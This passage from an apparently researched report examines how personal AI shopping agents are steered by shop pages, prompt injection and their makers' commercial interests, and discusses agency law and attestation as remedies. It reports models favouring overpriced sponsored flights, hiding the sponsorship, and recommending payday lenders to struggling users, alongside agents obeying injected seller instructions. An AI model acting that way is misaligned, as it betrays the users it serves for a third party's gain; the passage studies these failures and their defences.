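Travel regulation has come closest to giving users' agents access. Airlines once owned the reservation systems that travel agents used, and listed their own flights first. An EU code of 2009 required those systems to display flights neutrally, and required airlines that owned one to give competing systems the same fares and schedules. These rules protected travel agents and the systems they subscribed to, but did not give a passenger's own software the right to book. Utah passed a law in 2025 that requires social networks to support open protocols for moving users' data and connections between services from July 2026.

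Shops would be harder to standardise than banks, because a balance or a transfer means the same thing at every bank, while a kettle's colours, delivery date, warranty and returns policy vary between shops. A mandate could start with a few actions that are similar everywhere, such as searching, ordering, cancelling and returning. It would also have to specify who pays when an agent orders the wrong model and the customer returns it opened. Today the shop or the customer usually pays, and a shop that has to pay will have a fair reason to keep agents out.

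## How a page can steer the agent that reads it

Even if a law required shops to admit agents, each shop would still decide what to show them. An agent chooses from the offers it sees, and the page sets their order and labels. In the kettle example, the agent had access to a £23 offer, but the page steered it to one at £25. A platform that earns more from the more expensive sale can steer agents this way without blocking any of them.

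Shops have long steered human customers. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, reviewed regulators' reports and academic studies of online selling and sorted the practices they found into eight kinds. They then built nine mock marketplaces where they could switch each practice on or off, and sent AI agents to shop there.

### An experiment with nine marketplaces

In each of 52 tasks, an agent had to buy the one product out of about 70 that met every requirement in the request and was best on every preference. Li and colleagues ran each task in a plain version of the marketplace and in a steered version with all eight practices switched on. The products, prices and facts were the same in both. The steered version promoted six randomly chosen products, never the right one. It contained no false statements, and the agent could find every relevant fact before paying.

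Across five models, agents bought the right product 78.6% of the time on the plain version of the site and 17.3% on the steered version. Purchases of the six promoted products rose from 1.3% to 62.8%, accounting for most of the mistakes on the steered version. The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, went from buying the right product 91.0% of the time to 53.8%.

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-Sol with one practice at a time in their general store, with 60 purchases for each.

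| Practice switched on | What the agent meets | Bought the right product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | A neutral order | 100% |
| Sponsored placement | Promoted products in labelled slots near the top | 63.3% |
| Preferential ranking | Promoted products first in the ordinary results | 75.0% |
| Drip pricing | A low price first, the full price later | 83.3% |
| Defaults and bundles | Extras already selected | 90.0% |
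| Promotional framing | Discount badges and reference prices | 93.3% |
| Obstruction | Extra steps to reach other products or undo a default | 95.0% |
| Trust signals | Badges and prominent reviews | 96.7% |
| Scarcity and popularity | Low-stock and high-demand notices | 98.3% |
| All eight | All of the above | 51.7% |

The last few practices, each used alone, led to between one and four lost purchases out of 60, which could be chance. The large effects come from controlling what the agent sees first and when the price appears.

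These figures don't predict how often agents fail in real shops. A real shop sometimes promotes the product that suits the user best, which the experiment ruled out. But real shops also use fake reviews and invented discounts, which Li and colleagues left out.

### Position and labels

In a further test, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product from its normal place to a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. After it, they opened the page in all 60 and bought the product in 48. Because agents had usually found and rejected the product before the move, greater visibility explains only part of the change.

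Position matters even more in a large shop. In a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6-Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting, which lets it work longer on each step. It bought the right product in 90% of runs in the plain version but in none of the 50 runs in the steered version. In each steered run it stopped on the first page, although it could have sorted or filtered the results.

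An earlier study seems to contradict this. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models of that year a page of eight products in two rows and randomly varied the products' positions, labels and prices. If agents would otherwise have had a 10% chance of choosing a product, a "Sponsored" label cut that chance to about 8% or 9%, while an "Overall Pick" badge from the platform raised it to between 20% and 43%.

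The two studies are compatible, because Allouah and colleagues measured the effect of the sponsored label separately from the effect of position on the page. All three models favoured products in the top row. A sponsored product can lose a little from its label and gain much more from its position, so an agent that penalises sponsored labels may still buy the sponsored product.

Agents favour different positions on a page depending on the model. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top, so test results for one version may be a poor guide to the next. The bias also persisted when the agents received a ranked list of product data instead of a page, so structured integration doesn't remove it.

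The order in which offers arrive can also affect an agent's choice. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents exchanged messages with agents for restaurants and building contractors. The strongest models showed little bias towards businesses at the top of the search results, but every model favoured the first offer to arrive, which won between 60% and 100% of the time. A platform that carries such messages could favour a seller by delivering its offers sooner.

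### Late prices and misleading designs

With drip pricing, the search results might show the price of a laptop with little memory, while the price with the memory the user asked for appears only on the product page. An agent that compares only the first prices it sees will often pick the wrong product. When Li and colleagues switched on this practice alone, GPT-5.6-Terra, a smaller model than Sol, wrongly bought the drip-priced product in 35 of 60 runs.

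Other designs mislead more directly. A page may have a pre-ticked box for insurance, a hidden button for closing an advertisement, or a question with a double negative. Researchers call these designs dark patterns and disagree about whether agents fall for them more than people do.

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, built 600 web pages with misleading designs and saved copies of 100 real ones. On the built pages, six agents fell for the design 60% to 79% of the time, compared with 31% for people. On the copies of real pages, the agents fell for it 55% to 71% of the time and people 33%. The agents almost never failed on versions without the misleading design.

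In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) added misleading designs to 55 live websites and gave 313 tasks to 29 people and five agents. The people avoided 67.5% of the designs, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. A statistical test found no overall difference.

Cuvin and colleagues let an agent attempt each task and used the result to make the design harder, which could have favoured tricks that work especially well on agents. This may explain part of the disagreement, but it does not explain the gap on the real pages. Guo and colleagues' participants were young, well educated and used to shopping online, so other people might do worse. Neither study suggests that an agent is safer from these designs than its user would be. In Guo and colleagues' study, people and agents together avoided hidden information only 11% of the time and preselected options 29% of the time.

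The way an agent reads a page also affects which tricks work on it. Agents that used the page's code as well as screenshots avoided at least 93% of pop-up advertisements, while those that used only screenshots avoided about 66%. But two of the three agents that used the code did much worse than the agents that used only screenshots when advertisements were disguised as ordinary buttons. In one case, the software had labelled the button for the agent but left out the word "Advertisement" above it.

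### Whether more capable models resist better

In 2025, larger models and longer reasoning seemed to make agents easier to mislead. Cuvin and colleagues found that misleading designs worked on the smallest Qwen 2.5 model 38.5% of the time and on the largest 73.7% of the time. The designs also worked more often when Gemini 2.5 Flash had more room to reason. In one task, the model dismissed a pop-up for an air fryer as marketing when it reasoned briefly. When it reasoned for longer, it closed the pop-up but later took it as a sign that the air fryer might be good, and bought it.

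Small models may look resistant because they fail before a trick can work. The smallest Qwen completed only 11.7% of its tasks. Li and colleagues saw something similar with Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, which rarely bought promoted products but also never bought the right product.

Newer models resist steering better in Li and colleagues' general store. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which have no reasoning setting, scored at or near zero in the steered version, as did GPT-5 at the low setting. GPT-5.5 scored 11.7% at the low setting, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 51.7% at the low setting and 90.0% at the high one. These results are a better guide to current agents than Cuvin and colleagues' result, although they concern truthful pages and Cuvin and colleagues' result concerns deceptive ones. Sol scored zero at the high setting in the shop with 2,112 products, so its resistance depends heavily on how much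 there is to search.

### Different pages for agents, and text addressed to them

A website that recognises an agent could show it a different page or a higher price. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) looked for this by using 15 declared agent identities to visit popular websites and a sample of smaller ones. Few sites served content written only for agents, but about one in five refused the agent. Most of these refusals were not in any published policy and stopped when the agent claimed to be an ordinary browser.

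A refusal can also steer the user, and on most of the affected pages it changed what the agent told the user. If an agent doesn't mention a shop it couldn't open, it may present the best remaining offer as the best available. Price differences are harder to investigate, especially for logged-in customers, because a price can vary with the account, time or place.

Prompt injection, the hidden instructions that Google warns Gemini's users about, works because the model receives both the page and the user's request as text, and may treat the page's words as the user's. A seller could put such instructions in a product description without the platform's help. In Bansal and colleagues' simulation, some businesses used injected instructions, while others used invented awards, fake reviews or scare stories about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this manipulation, and Gemini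 2.5 Flash was partly vulnerable to the more forceful instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the business that had injected instructions. These models date from 2025, so the results are better evidence that resistance varies between models than that today's agents would behave the same way.

Platforms have less reason than sellers to use prompt injection. A platform can get much the same result by selling the top slot, which is normal business, while a hidden instruction to the agent would be hard to defend if someone found it.

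The evidence therefore shows that websites steer people and refuse access to many agents. In experiments, designs made to steer people also worked on agents. Lin and colleagues predicted that platforms would build pages to mislead agents, but the experiments do not show a platform doing this. A platform may not need to, since an agent that uses the ordinary page is already exposed to the steering designed for people.

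### What the top position costs the buyer

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured steering in terms of price. They showed a model two closely matched products and gave one an advantage, such as a claim that it was a bestseller. Then they raised that product's price until the model chose it no more than half the time. The advantage's *price-equivalent* is the smallest price difference that achieves this, as a fraction of the other product's price.

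They ran 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines, mostly on older AI models. The table applies some of their results to the £23 kettle, assuming the percentages would be the same.

| Advantage | Model | Price-equivalent | Price at which the kettle still wins half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First position | Models that respond strongly to price | At most 3.2% | At most £23.74 |
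| First position | GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | £26.22 |
| "Only a few left in stock" | GPT-4o | 1.6% | £23.37 |
| Bestseller with over 10,000 customers | GPT-4o | 12.9% | £25.97 |
| Recommended by experts | GPT-4o | 19.8% | £27.55 |

The £25 kettle costs 8.7% more than the £23 one. Listing it first would usually be enough for GPT-4o mini to choose it, but not for a model that responds strongly to price. If it were labelled a bestseller, GPT-4o would usually choose it too.

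Even the small effect adds up. If an agent overpays by 74p half the time, its user loses an average of 37p per purchase, or £37 over 100 purchases, and would probably never notice. Across ten million orders, buyers would lose £3.7 million, and sellers would have reason to pay the platform part of that for the slot.

An agent may be right to pay somewhat more for a bestseller, because a popular kettle may really be better. But wording that adds no information can also raise the price an agent accepts. GPT-4o accepted a 22.3% higher price for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for a pair that 1 in 10 return. Llama 3.3 70B showed no preference.

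Allouah and colleagues' estimates are much higher. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price. The products in their study differed in brand, rating and reviews, which gave the agent other ways to justify its choice, while Buecheler and colleagues' pairs differed in little except price. A user who asks for a specific model of kettle is therefore probably safer than one who asks for "a good kettle".

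### Defences and the access they need

Telling an agent to be careful helps only a little. Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore position, but the bias remained. Cuvin and colleagues described dark patterns to their agents and told them to avoid these designs, which reduced the designs' effectiveness by 12% on average. Using a second model to inspect each page and point out suspicious elements reduced it by 28.6%.

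Li and colleagues had more success by changing the agent's procedure. Before it opens the shop, their agent writes down the user's requirements and preferences, which it can't change later. Before it buys, it can call a checking tool that prompts it for evidence that it has searched widely enough and settled the important facts. In the general store, this raised GPT-5.6-Terra from 11.7% to 66.7%, while it reached only 30.0% with written advice to do much the same. In the large shop, the procedure raised GPT-5.6-Sol from zero to 80.0%. Agents using the procedure in the general store took 2.6 times as long as the ordinary agent.

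The procedure also needs a capable model. Qwen3.5-27B, which is small enough for users to run on their own hardware, reached only 4.2% with it, and 22.9% after extra training. People who choose such an agent to avoid a large company's influence may therefore be easier for shops to steer.

A platform could also make it harder for the agent to check that it has seen every result. The agent relies on the total number of results or a numbered list of pages, and a shop could remove both. It could also limit how fast visitors browse, as many shops do. Li and colleagues' mock sites require visitors to prove they are human after 80 requests in five minutes, so an agent that quickly opened all 88 pages of results would trigger the test.

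Reordering the offers takes less work. The agent copies them into a list, shuffles the list before each of several choices, and takes the offer it picks most often. Shuffling cancels the advantage of being first, but it cannot recover an offer that the site left out or put on a page the agent never opened. It also does little for a model that nearly always takes the first option, because the result is then close to random.

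Comparing across sites is the best protection against one shop's ranking, since that shop doesn't control the others' pages. But shops that block agents weaken this defence more than any other. In the kettle example, an agent that saw the £20 offer would know that the £23 and £25 offers were poor deals, but the shop selling at £20 blocks the agent. More offers can also confuse an agent. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. An agent might avoid this by collecting the offers first and having ordinary software sort them by total price.

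An agent can also follow a rule that nothing on a page may change what the user asked for or approve a payment. This is more workable than ignoring every instruction on the page, because the agent has to follow some of them, such as a request for a postcode, to complete a purchase. The rule helps against prompt injection but not against ranking or prices shown late, which involve no instructions.

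Asking the user is most useful when she has left a trade-off open. The agents in Li and colleagues' study tended to invent a priority instead of asking a short question that would have settled it. When a request named two preferences without ranking them, GPT-5.6-Sol usually bought the product that was best on the first preference, among those it had seen. It did so in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other.

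But a user can only judge what her agent shows her. She could decide better if it also told her which shops had refused it and how many results it had left unread. A platform may resist even this, since how Muse presents search results is one issue in Meta's talks with Amazon.

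## When the agent's maker has interests of its own

An agent that detects every trick on a shop's page may still buy the kettle that earns its maker a commission. In the kettle example, that choice cost the user £2, her only loss that counted as disloyalty. A shop has to mislead someone else's agent, but the agent's maker can tell it what to prefer, because the maker writes its standing instructions and chooses or trains its model.

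### Instructions and training

Before a user types anything, the maker gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. According to PPC Land, Muse's system prompt begins "Your purpose is to make your user's life better." A maker could as easily add a line telling its agent to favour certain shops.

When instructions conflict, the model follows an order of priority learned in training. OpenAI's rules, for example, put the user's instructions third, after its own and the developer's. This order lets a bank's assistant refuse a customer's instruction to raise a payment limit, and a model that ranks the text of web pages below all three parties is harder to hijack. But the order also helps sponsors. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Just Ask for a Table* that a sponsorship line in a system prompt works because the user's instructions rank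 below it.

Some makers limit what developers can ask their models to do. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets businesses restrict what the model does for users but not turn it against users' basic interests. It is unclear whether recommending an overpriced flight would violate that limit.

A developer can also build in a preference through training, which leaves less evidence. Riedl and Desai describe the usual process, in which the developer first shows the model examples of good responses, then scores the model's own responses and adjusts it towards those that score well. Most developers aim for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which Riedl and Desai consider insufficient because loyalty is missing. An agent that pays $450 for something available at $425 has completed the task and need not have lied. If the developer's scores also rewarded sales through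 partners, the model would learn to prefer those partners, and nobody could find that preference by reading the system prompt.

Models may favour their makers even if nobody planned it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models associated their maker and its chief executive with "good" more strongly than they did rival companies. The preference depended partly on which model the system was told it was. The test measured word associations, so it doesn't establish that Gemini would send a shopper to Google. The evidence on sponsored products is much more direct.

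### What makers earn and what they promise

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the US on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the programme was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August and had reached 89 countries by October.

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's main promise is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI labels the ads, displays them apart from the answer, and uses a separate system to choose them. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) explains that this system turns the conversation into search queries to find possible ads, and that a language model interprets what the user wants, over several messages if necessary. Advertisers then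 compete in an auction where relevance counts as well as price, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

Keeping the two systems apart is a safeguard. OpenAI also reports that ads have not affected its measures of users' trust. This is weak evidence of loyalty, because a user who never sees a better offer has no reason to lose trust.

Commissions are harder to separate from recommendations. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT, with the shop paying OpenAI a fee. OpenAI said the fee did not affect product results, but Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) reports that when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether they offered Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. Both statements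 can be true, because buying inside the chat is convenient and users may want ChatGPT to prefer shops that allow it. But those shops also paid OpenAI, so they had an advantage over otherwise equal shops that paid nothing.

Ads from existing Google search and shopping campaigns can appear above and below AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, and in some countries inside them. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports on a count of these ads before the Christmas shopping season. Google said in December 2025 that it had no plans for ads in the Gemini app, but that doesn't rule out adding them later.

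Meta has promised to keep Muse's conversations out of its advertising systems, but it has a lot to gain from reversing that promise, since advertising earned it $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026. It has not promised to stop payments from influencing which shops Muse chooses. Shops on Shopify may have an advantage even without paying for it, because Muse can search Shopify's product catalogue directly but has to browse most other shops page by page, which is slower and less reliable.

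When Amazon announced Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, it described features that could save users money, such as a year of price history and automatic purchases at a target price. The announcement contains no commitment about advertising or how the assistant treats Amazon's own brands. Amazon began placing ads in the assistant's predecessor, Rufus, in 2024.

Anthropic has made the broadest promise, saying that Claude will show no ads, that advertisers will not influence its responses, and that it will not include product placements users didn't ask for. Without ad revenue, Anthropic depends on subscriptions and business customers. OpenAI defends advertising on the grounds that it pays for wider free access, which benefits people who can't afford a subscription.

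Less visible contracts can matter too. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' product recommendations, points out that licensing deals with publishers affect which sources an assistant can use. Makers also pay to reach users. In a 2025 US antitrust case, a Google executive testified that Google was paying Samsung every month to preinstall Gemini. The court later banned exclusive deals of this kind but let Google keep paying for placement. Such payments don't bias any particular recommendation, but they increase how much a company needs to earn from each user.

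### Tests with sponsored products

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a company's interests conflict with a user's. They asked 23 models to act as a travel assistant for a company that earned commissions from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. When a user asked for a flight, the model had to recommend one of two, and the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

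In a second test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Models often brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and many didn't disclose the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship when raising an alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
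| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 95–100% |

The ranges in the last column cover richer and poorer users and, for some models, different amounts of reasoning. Claude recommended the expensive flight least often of these five models but was also the least likely to mention sponsorship, so testing only one behaviour could give a misleading impression of a model. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices or flight times, so a user who checked those facts would have found nothing wrong.

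On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. They responded less consistently to the size of the commission, which suggests that a request to favour a sponsor matters more than how much the sponsor pays. Telling a model to consider only the customer's interests often helped, but it doesn't guarantee loyalty, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

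Maier and colleagues repeated the flight test on ten open models and two older OpenAI models, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% and 53.0% of the time. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero. This defence is easy and effective, but the user has to know she needs it. It also covers only the offers the agent has found, so it wouldn't help if the agent never searched the cheaper shop.

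They also repeated a harsher test, in which they used the system prompt to ask the model to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. The user said they were in financial trouble. Both OpenAI models named a payday lender or payday loans in all 200 of their trials, and the open models did so in 95.8% of theirs.

These experiments measure how models respond when a company asks them to favour a sponsor. They don't show that OpenAI or Google has asked for this in its own products. Results also change as companies update their models. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time in the second study, compared with the 71% that Maier and colleagues infer from the first.

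A maker can also favour a sponsor through the questions its agent asks, without touching the final ranking. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this with a simulated shopping assistant. Suppose the sponsor's kettle boils fastest but is loud. The assistant asks the user how much she cares about speed, but not about noise. She answers truthfully, and the program that ranks the kettles follows her answers and has no information about who the sponsor is. She may still get a kettle she dislikes, and an inspector who examined only the ranking would find it neutral.

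### The accusations against Honey

Honey is a free browser extension that searches for discount codes at checkout. PayPal bought it in 2020 for about $4 billion. Honey earns commissions from shops, which commonly pay whoever provided the last link the customer clicked before buying. A cookie, a small file in the customer's browser, records whose link that was.

In December 2024 a YouTuber known as MegaLag accused Honey of replacing other people's affiliate cookies with its own at checkout, even when it had found no discount. If so, Honey was collecting commissions that would otherwise have gone to the reviewers who sent the customer to the shop. He also alleged that Honey's partner shops could control which codes it offered, so that Honey told users they had the best deal when better codes existed.

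PayPal replied that Honey followed industry rules and practices, including payment for the last click. In March 2025 Google tightened Chrome's extension store rules so that an extension may add its own commission link only if the user gets a direct benefit, such as a discount.

Video creators sued PayPal in a federal court in California over the commissions. In November 2025 the judge dismissed their complaint because they had not adequately alleged that Honey had cost them particular commissions, but let them file a new one. The judge did not decide whether MegaLag's accusations were true.

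The accusation about discount codes matters more for loyalty because it concerns the people who installed Honey to save money. But these shoppers are less likely to sue than creators, who can look for a fall in their commissions. A shopper would first have to discover that a better code existed, and might then have lost only £3. Users of personal agents would have the same difficulty, and an agent can do more harm than a coupon finder because it may also choose the shop.

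### What the law expects of an agent

Agency law requires an agent, meaning a person or company that acts for someone else (the principal), to act loyally for the principal's benefit. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt lists what this duty forbids in the US. An agent may not take a material benefit from a deal made for the principal, support the other side in that deal, or compete with the principal. An agent also may not use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes.

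In an example from Riedl and Desai, a buyer is willing to spend $10,000 on 100 widgets. Her agent buys them for $9,000, bills her $10,000 and keeps the difference. This is self-dealing even though she paid no more than she was willing to, and the $1,000 belongs to her.

A principal can agree to a conflict of interest, but only after the agent has disclosed the important facts, and the agent must still deal fairly. A line in the terms of service saying a company "may earn commissions" would probably not be enough. An agent who takes a secret commission may have to hand it over even if the principal lost nothing. This is close to Lange's strict test, which doesn't require a loss either.

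Software can't owe this duty of loyalty, because the law defines an agent as a person, which includes a company but not a program. A program also has no money of its own to repay a user, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter it. The duty therefore has to fall on a company, most naturally the one that makes the software. But the law treats a company as a user's agent only if both have agreed that the company will act on the user's behalf and under the user's control, and the maker can write terms that deny any such agreement.

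Courts don't always find a duty of loyalty when a business with its own interests helps a customer. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled on car dealers who had arranged loans for their customers and taken commissions from the lenders. It held that the dealers owed the customers no duty of loyalty, because they were plainly pursuing their own interest in selling cars. One customer still won under a consumer credit law, partly because the undisclosed commission was so large. A court might well compare Alexa for Shopping to the dealers, since shoppers know that Amazon is a shop. The comparison would be weaker for Muse, which Meta presents as working for its user.

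### Adapting the duty to software

Kolt suggests several rules that makers would have to build into their agents. An agent would tell its user about facts that might create a conflict of interest, and would not disclose information against her interests. He also raises the idea of presuming an agent disloyal unless there is an explanation of how its actions served the user. This would help the buyer who never saw the $425 offer, because the company has records of the search and she doesn't. Kolt concedes that translating loyalty into software is hard, and that it is partly the same problem as getting AI systems to pursue the right goals.

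In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) object to treating software as if it were a human agent. They use agency law to identify harms, then look for technical ways to avoid them. Software already has good answers to some of these problems, they find. An API, for instance, can prevent an agent from taking actions its user never authorised, which may work better than punishing a human agent afterwards. But computer science has no established equivalent of loyalty, so they want developers to add loyalty to their training goals. They also propose that agents explain their plans in advance so that users can stop a bad purchase.

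The two approaches depend on each other. A legal duty doesn't make a model loyal unless developers know how to train and test for loyalty. And a company that earns commissions has little reason to train its agent to ignore them unless a law, a contract or its competitors give it one.

### Problems with a duty of loyalty

Disclosure is the easiest version of the duty to write into law, but it may not change much. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes an experiment with 179 people in which a chatbot included advertisements in its answers. The participants had trouble noticing the ads and preferred answers with hidden ones. They tried to change their advertising settings by asking the chatbot instead of clicking on a disclosure notice. Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that human advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased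 advice than those who did not, and that the people they advised failed to discount it enough. Reviewers and rival makers might still use disclosures that ordinary users ignore.

A duty to act in the user's "best interests" requires more, but it is hard to judge whether an agent has met it. A £23 kettle that arrives tomorrow may be better for one user than a £20 kettle that arrives next week, and the agent may not know which the user would prefer. A court could more easily decide whether a payment influenced the choice. The strictest rule would ban commissions, but that would remove one way to fund free agents.

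A milder rule could require commissions to be the same flat fee on every order. If every shop instead pays the maker 5% of the price, the maker earns £1.35 on the £27 kettle and £1.15 on the £23 one, so it gains 20p from a choice that costs the user an extra £4. A flat fee would remove that incentive, but the maker would still prefer either kettle to one from a shop that pays nothing, and any purchase to none.

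Loyalty to one user can also conflict with duties to other people. Meta advertises that Muse can help someone sell a car for more. If the buyer uses Muse too, Meta is acting for both sides, and every extra £100 for the seller costs the buyer £100. A human agent in this position would need informed consent from both. Meta could stop the two agents from sharing information, but it would still control how hard each bargains.

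The other party may also have a right to information. Riedl and Desai point out that agency law protects people who deal with an agent, partly by encouraging disclosure of whom the agent represents. But a shopper may want to stay anonymous so that a shop can't use her purchase history to charge her more. If the car has bad brakes, its owner may want Muse to keep quiet about them, but a duty of loyalty wouldn't exempt Muse's maker from fraud law.

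### Laws and bills

As of early December 2026, no law in the US, the EU or the UK appears to impose a general duty of loyalty on makers of personal agents. The Senate proposals mentioned earlier include a duty of care for large platforms that offer agents, but an agent could be careful without being loyal. For example, it could carefully compare delivery charges, warranties and reviews, but only for shops that pay its maker. Whether that breached the duty would depend on how Congress and the courts defined it.

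Existing consumer law covers some of the same conduct. Wu and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission regards a ranking as deceptive if it appears objective but secretly depends on payment. Since 2022 EU law has also banned search results that hide paid placement. It is less clear how that ban applies when an agent buys something without showing its user any results. The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and an extra £2 on a kettle would be far too small to count.

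## What a guarantee of loyalty would need

Meta instructs Muse to make its user's life better, and OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, but users can't check either statement. A guarantee would need evidence that someone outside the company can test, and the proposed safeguards provide different kinds of evidence. In the kettle example, the user lost £3 to blocked access, £2 to steering and £2 to her agent's maker.

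| Safeguard | Loss it can reduce | What it can prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model on the user's device, or one with open weights | Maker's conflict | The model has not changed since she downloaded it |
| Remote computing with attestation | Maker's conflict | Which program ran on the server |
| Sending only the data a task needs | Steering; perhaps some blocked access | What the service received |
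| Portable memory and permissions | Maker's conflict, through the threat of leaving | Nothing directly |
| Signed records of actions | Steering and maker's conflict, after the event | Nobody has altered the record |
| Payment by the user alone | Maker's conflict | The maker takes no commissions, if someone audits its accounts |
| Paired tests | Maker's conflict | Whether a commission changed choices in the conditions tested |

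None of these would recover much of the £3, because a shop can refuse a loyal agent as easily as a disloyal one.

### A model the user controls

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. A user who runs one on her own computer writes its standing instructions herself, so no company can add an instruction to favor partner shops. The model also stays the same until she replaces it. Kapoor and colleagues consider open weights probably essential, because an agent built on OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models is secure only as long as those companies keep their current strategy.

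A local agent also keeps private information on the user's device. Zhang and colleagues point out that the signals a good assistant needs, such as her location, meetings and budget, are already together on the phone. They argue for this design but report no tests of it.

But a downloaded model may have acquired a preference in training, and nobody can reliably detect that by inspecting its billions of parameters. Alibaba publishes some of the leading open models and also owns Taobao, so it would gain from a model that favoured Taobao, though this doesn't show that it has built one. Licences are another obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues expected Meta and Google to forbid the use of their open models in agents that take revenue from their platforms.

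The bigger problem with running an agent on the user's own device is capability. In 2025 Kapoor and colleagues thought that running a useful agent entirely this way would be infeasible for some time. In the mock-shop experiments described earlier, a model small enough for home use rarely bought the right product, even with extra training. A user who relied on such a model could therefore save the £2 she lost to her agent's maker but lose more than that to steering.

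### What attestation proves

Larger models run in data centres, where the user has to trust whoever operates the servers. Attestation reduces how much she has to take on trust. Apps already use it to check users' phones, and a phone can use it to check a company's server. Apple does this for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone's own model. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process:

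1. Apple photographs the components of each server before sealing it, and inspects the server again at the data centre. The server then receives a certificate for cryptographic keys that its security chip will not release.
2. Apple enters a fingerprint of each software release in a public log, from which it cannot delete anything unnoticed. It also publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it.
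3. The server runs only code that Apple has signed. Its hardware produces the attestation, a signed statement of the software's fingerprint.
4. The user's phone obtains a list of available servers, checks their certificates and compares their fingerprints with the log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it. Another company relays the request, which hides the phone's network address from Apple.
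6. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

If Apple secretly installed a version of the software that kept copies of requests, that version's fingerprint would not be in the log and phones would not use it. If Apple did log the version, researchers could find the code that makes the copies, but they might have to wait because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish software after logging it.

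The process still depends on Apple. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early review by a security company, objected that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what the system can guarantee to users. In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, including those where a model uses tools as an agent does. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation of the most sensitive components there relies on at least two independent vendors, which partly answers the objection. But Apple's devices still accept only software Apple has approved, so a user can't run a rival's agent there.

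Attestation confirms which program a server is running, but not whether that program is loyal to the user. Suppose an agent's code contains a rule to prefer partner shops whenever their price is within £5 of the best offer. A server running that agent would still pass every check. Researchers could find the rule in the published code, but the code would contain no such rule if the maker had trained the same preference into the model.

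The fingerprint also does not cover everything that influences an agent. In Apple's system, the phone sends the prompt with each request, so the server's attestation would not cover a sentence in the prompt that favoured a partner. The fingerprint also leaves out the prices and rankings a shopping agent fetches while it works. To support a claim of loyalty, an attestation would have to cover the model, its standing instructions and the code that decides where to search.

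Attestation is more useful combined with an audit. An auditor could test one version of an agent and publish that version's fingerprint with the results, and users' devices could then refuse any other version. Otherwise, a company could give the auditor a more loyal agent than it gives its customers.

### Sending less data

A shop needs a postcode to quote for delivery, and an address and payment once the user buys, but not her calendar or income. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that agents routinely get much broader access to accounts and files than any single task requires.

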